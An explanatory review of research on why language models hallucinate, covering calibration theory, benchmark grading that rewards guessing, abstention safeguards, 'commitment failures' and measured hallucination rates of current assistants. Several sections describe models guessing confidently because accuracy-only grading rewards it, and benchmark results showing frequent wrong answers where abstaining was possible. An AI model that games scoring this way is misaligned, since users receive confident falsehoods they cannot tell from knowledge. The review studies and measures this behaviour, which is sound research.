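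They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and had each model write 10,000 entries. An entry counted as a hallucination if it did not match a real film. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. At the top of that range, a calibrated model would have had to hallucinate almost every time. The bigram models could hallucinate less because their miscalibration also rose with the once-seen share.

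A bigram model is convenient for testing, but its short context also causes errors. It predicts a film's year from the genre alone, choosing years according to how often they follow that genre in the training data. It falls back on this answer prior even for films that appear in the data many times. Making a few films very common also leaves fewer others to confuse them with. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of once-seen facts from the effect of repetition in general.

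An earlier version of the paper gives some reason for caution about this. Miao and Kearns put more than 1,000 invented statements into the prompt of Google's Gemini. Hallucinations again rose with the once-seen share when a few statements were very common, but they found no relationship when repetitions followed a bell-shaped distribution. However, that distribution produced once-seen shares only between 70% and 90%, a narrow range in which to detect a relationship.

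To vary calibration separately, they held the once-seen share fixed and counted some of the training entries twice, which made the bigram models overconfident about those entries. In the earlier version, which used 5,000 training entries, doubling as few as 312 noticeably reduced hallucinations. The effect disappeared when they doubled every entry, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

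Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples. Hallucinations fell by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Accuracy at completing prompts stayed about the same. These results support the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, though they treat the bound as a guide and did not try to verify its exact size.

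The reduction in hallucination may come from falling back on frequent facts. A model that writes freely can avoid errors by sticking to statements it saw repeatedly, and Miao and Kearns warn that their method could make models produce the repeated facts too often. That strategy doesn't help when a user asks about a specific person the model doesn't know. Repeating biographies of Londoners in training might then make the model more likely to answer "London".

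### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers can train a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

This kind of grading also favours the most common answer. In the London example, always answering "London" earns an average of 0.20 points per question, while sampling earns 0.048 and abstaining earns nothing.

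A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has confidence c in its answer, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The threshold t is therefore the confidence above which answering pays.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for "London" at 20% confidence | Expected score for an answer at 80% confidence |
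|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −1.00 |

With t = 0.75, a model that answers "London" loses an average of 2.2 points per question and should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

In a follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether grading affects the apparent value of a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. They used 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. The results in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for four models that were among the best available in late 2025 were:

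| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score when told errors cost 1 point | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped by itself. Without that statement, GPT-5 would have scored 0.05 under the same penalty, so it could adjust its guessing to some extent. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

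The safeguard would miss some fallbacks on a common answer. If a model samples from the London answer prior, its two answers agree only 4.8% of the time, so it nearly always abstains. But if it picks the most probable city both times, the answers always agree and the safeguard accepts "London".

These results show that accuracy scores penalize a useful safeguard, but they don't show how much such scores have shaped the models people use. The reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues is more direct evidence about training, because its models guessed or abstained depending on the penalty for abstaining.

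### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can make a model miscalibrated in two ways. If the model learns to reply "I don't know" whenever it is asked where a stranger was born, it never names London, although 20% of strangers were born there. This makes it miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, but it makes no false statements. If it instead learns to answer "London" with 90% confidence, it is also miscalibrated, and it is wrong four times out of five.

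Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. The base model's probabilities for the four options closely matched how often those options were correct, but after reinforcement learning the probabilities no longer did. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. However, the test gave the model no way to abstain, so the results show only a change in confidence, not that worse calibration came with fewer false statements.

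Kalai and colleagues propose "behavioral calibration" for assistants, which means answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold stated in the prompt. By this standard, the four models in the SimpleQA experiment were badly calibrated at high thresholds. Behavioral calibration requires a usable signal of which facts the model has learned, and the known-entity directions in Gemma 2 may partly provide one.

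In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence of base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models. They looked at errors in which the model gave the right answer substantial probability but started with a token from a different answer. In the instruction-tuned models, the average probability of that wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the base models it stayed near 0.30.

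So instruction tuning seems to make larger models more confident in this type of mistake. The largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the others, which weakens the Qwen comparison, but the Llama models show the same pattern. Du's group found that post-training hardly changes the output weights of entropy neurons, so those weights are an unlikely cause of the added confidence.

### Errors when the right answer is available

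Yeom and colleagues' main finding is that models often give a wrong answer even when they assign the right one a substantial probability. They asked nine instruction-tuned models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 3,000 questions each from two trivia datasets. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

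| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 128 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 114 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 170 |

Across the nine models, commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of errors, but only about a fifth of these failures were wrong from the first token. In the rest, the model began with a token that fitted the right answer but completed it incorrectly, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had "Adam Smith" available. The researchers also marked an answer correct only if it contained a listed name, so a correct answer in an unlisted wording could count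 as a commitment failure.

The cases that were wrong from the first token are clearer. In one, the correct answwas Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave three ways of starting that answer, "Saint", "St" and "C", probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131, a total of 0.490. It gave "Mos", the beginning of another answer, 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it chose "Mos". Adding up the probabilities of the different ways to start the same answer would have avoided this error.

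This splitting was most common in small models and base models. In the large instruction-tuned models, nearly all the probability of the right answer was on one token, but a wrong token had more. In Qwen3.5 9B, Yeom's group found that the most probable token for the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in these failures and 0.78 in correct answers. Part of this gap follows from how failures are defined, because no token for the right answer can have a probability above 0.5 if a wrong token is the most probable one.

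A total of 0.2 also doesn't prove that the model knows the fact. Suppose 40% of strangers were born in London, 30% in Leeds and the rest in many small towns. A model that assigns these same probabilities to every stranger always picks London and is wrong 60% of the time. Half of those errors are about people born in Leeds, which the model gave a probability of 0.3. These errors would all count as commitment failures, even though the model knew nothing about any individual.

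*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests availability differently, by separating errors that disappear when the researcher rephrases the question from those that recur under every phrasing. If any phrasing produces the right answer, the fact counts as accessible. This is more direct evidence than the probability of a first token, but a lucky guess can also make a fact count as accessible. A model that samples "London" with a probability of 20% has an 89% chance of giving the right answer about a Londoner at least once in ten independent attempts. A control with invented people would show how many apparent recoveries come from the answer prior.

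Neither way of sorting errors shows whether the wrong answers are common. For commitment failures, one could compare how frequent the wrong answer is, among answers of the same type, with how frequent the right answer the model chose it over is. If the wrong answer is usually more frequent, the answer prior may have outweighed evidence that the model did have.

### Saying how sure it is

An assistant could also answer "London, but I'm only 20% sure", which in the London example would be accurate and much less misleading than "London" alone. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examined where such statements of confidence come from, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions and then chose a confidence category, without writing out any reasoning.

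The researchers found that the model assesses its answer before it reaches the request for a confidence rating. Information about confidence collects at the line break just after the answer, mostly in layers 21 to 25, and reaches the position where the model states its confidence around layers 30 to 35. To test this, they took an answer for which the model had stated high confidence and replaced the vector at its line break with one from a low-confidence answer. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Using a vector from another high-confidence answer had a much smaller effect.

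The stored information also predicted stated confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens alone did, so a model's stated confidence reflects more than how probable its words were.

Gemma's stated confidence was useful but imprecise, differing from actual accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 71% of the time (chance is 50%). The experiments did not test whether a common answer makes the model more confident than a rare one. If it does, a model would be most misleading about strangers when it falls back on the answer prior.

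### How often current assistants guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
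| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum effort | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High effort | 4% | October 2026 |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The gap between 4% and 59% shows that leading models differ greatly in how they respond when they lack an answer, and that frequent guessing is avoidable.

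The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines 8 times. A model that answers only 40 correctly and has a rate of 20% also gives 12 wrong answers, but it declines 48 times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so it had fewer questions left to guess on than most models.

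These rates don't show whether models fall back on common answers, because they count wrong answers without checking whether they are common ones. A model that always answered "London" and one that invented a different village for each person could have the same rate. The rates don't measure calibration either, since the test records whether a model answered but not how confident it was. To look for the fallback, researchers would need to group the wrong answers by type of question and compare how often a model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct for questions of that type.
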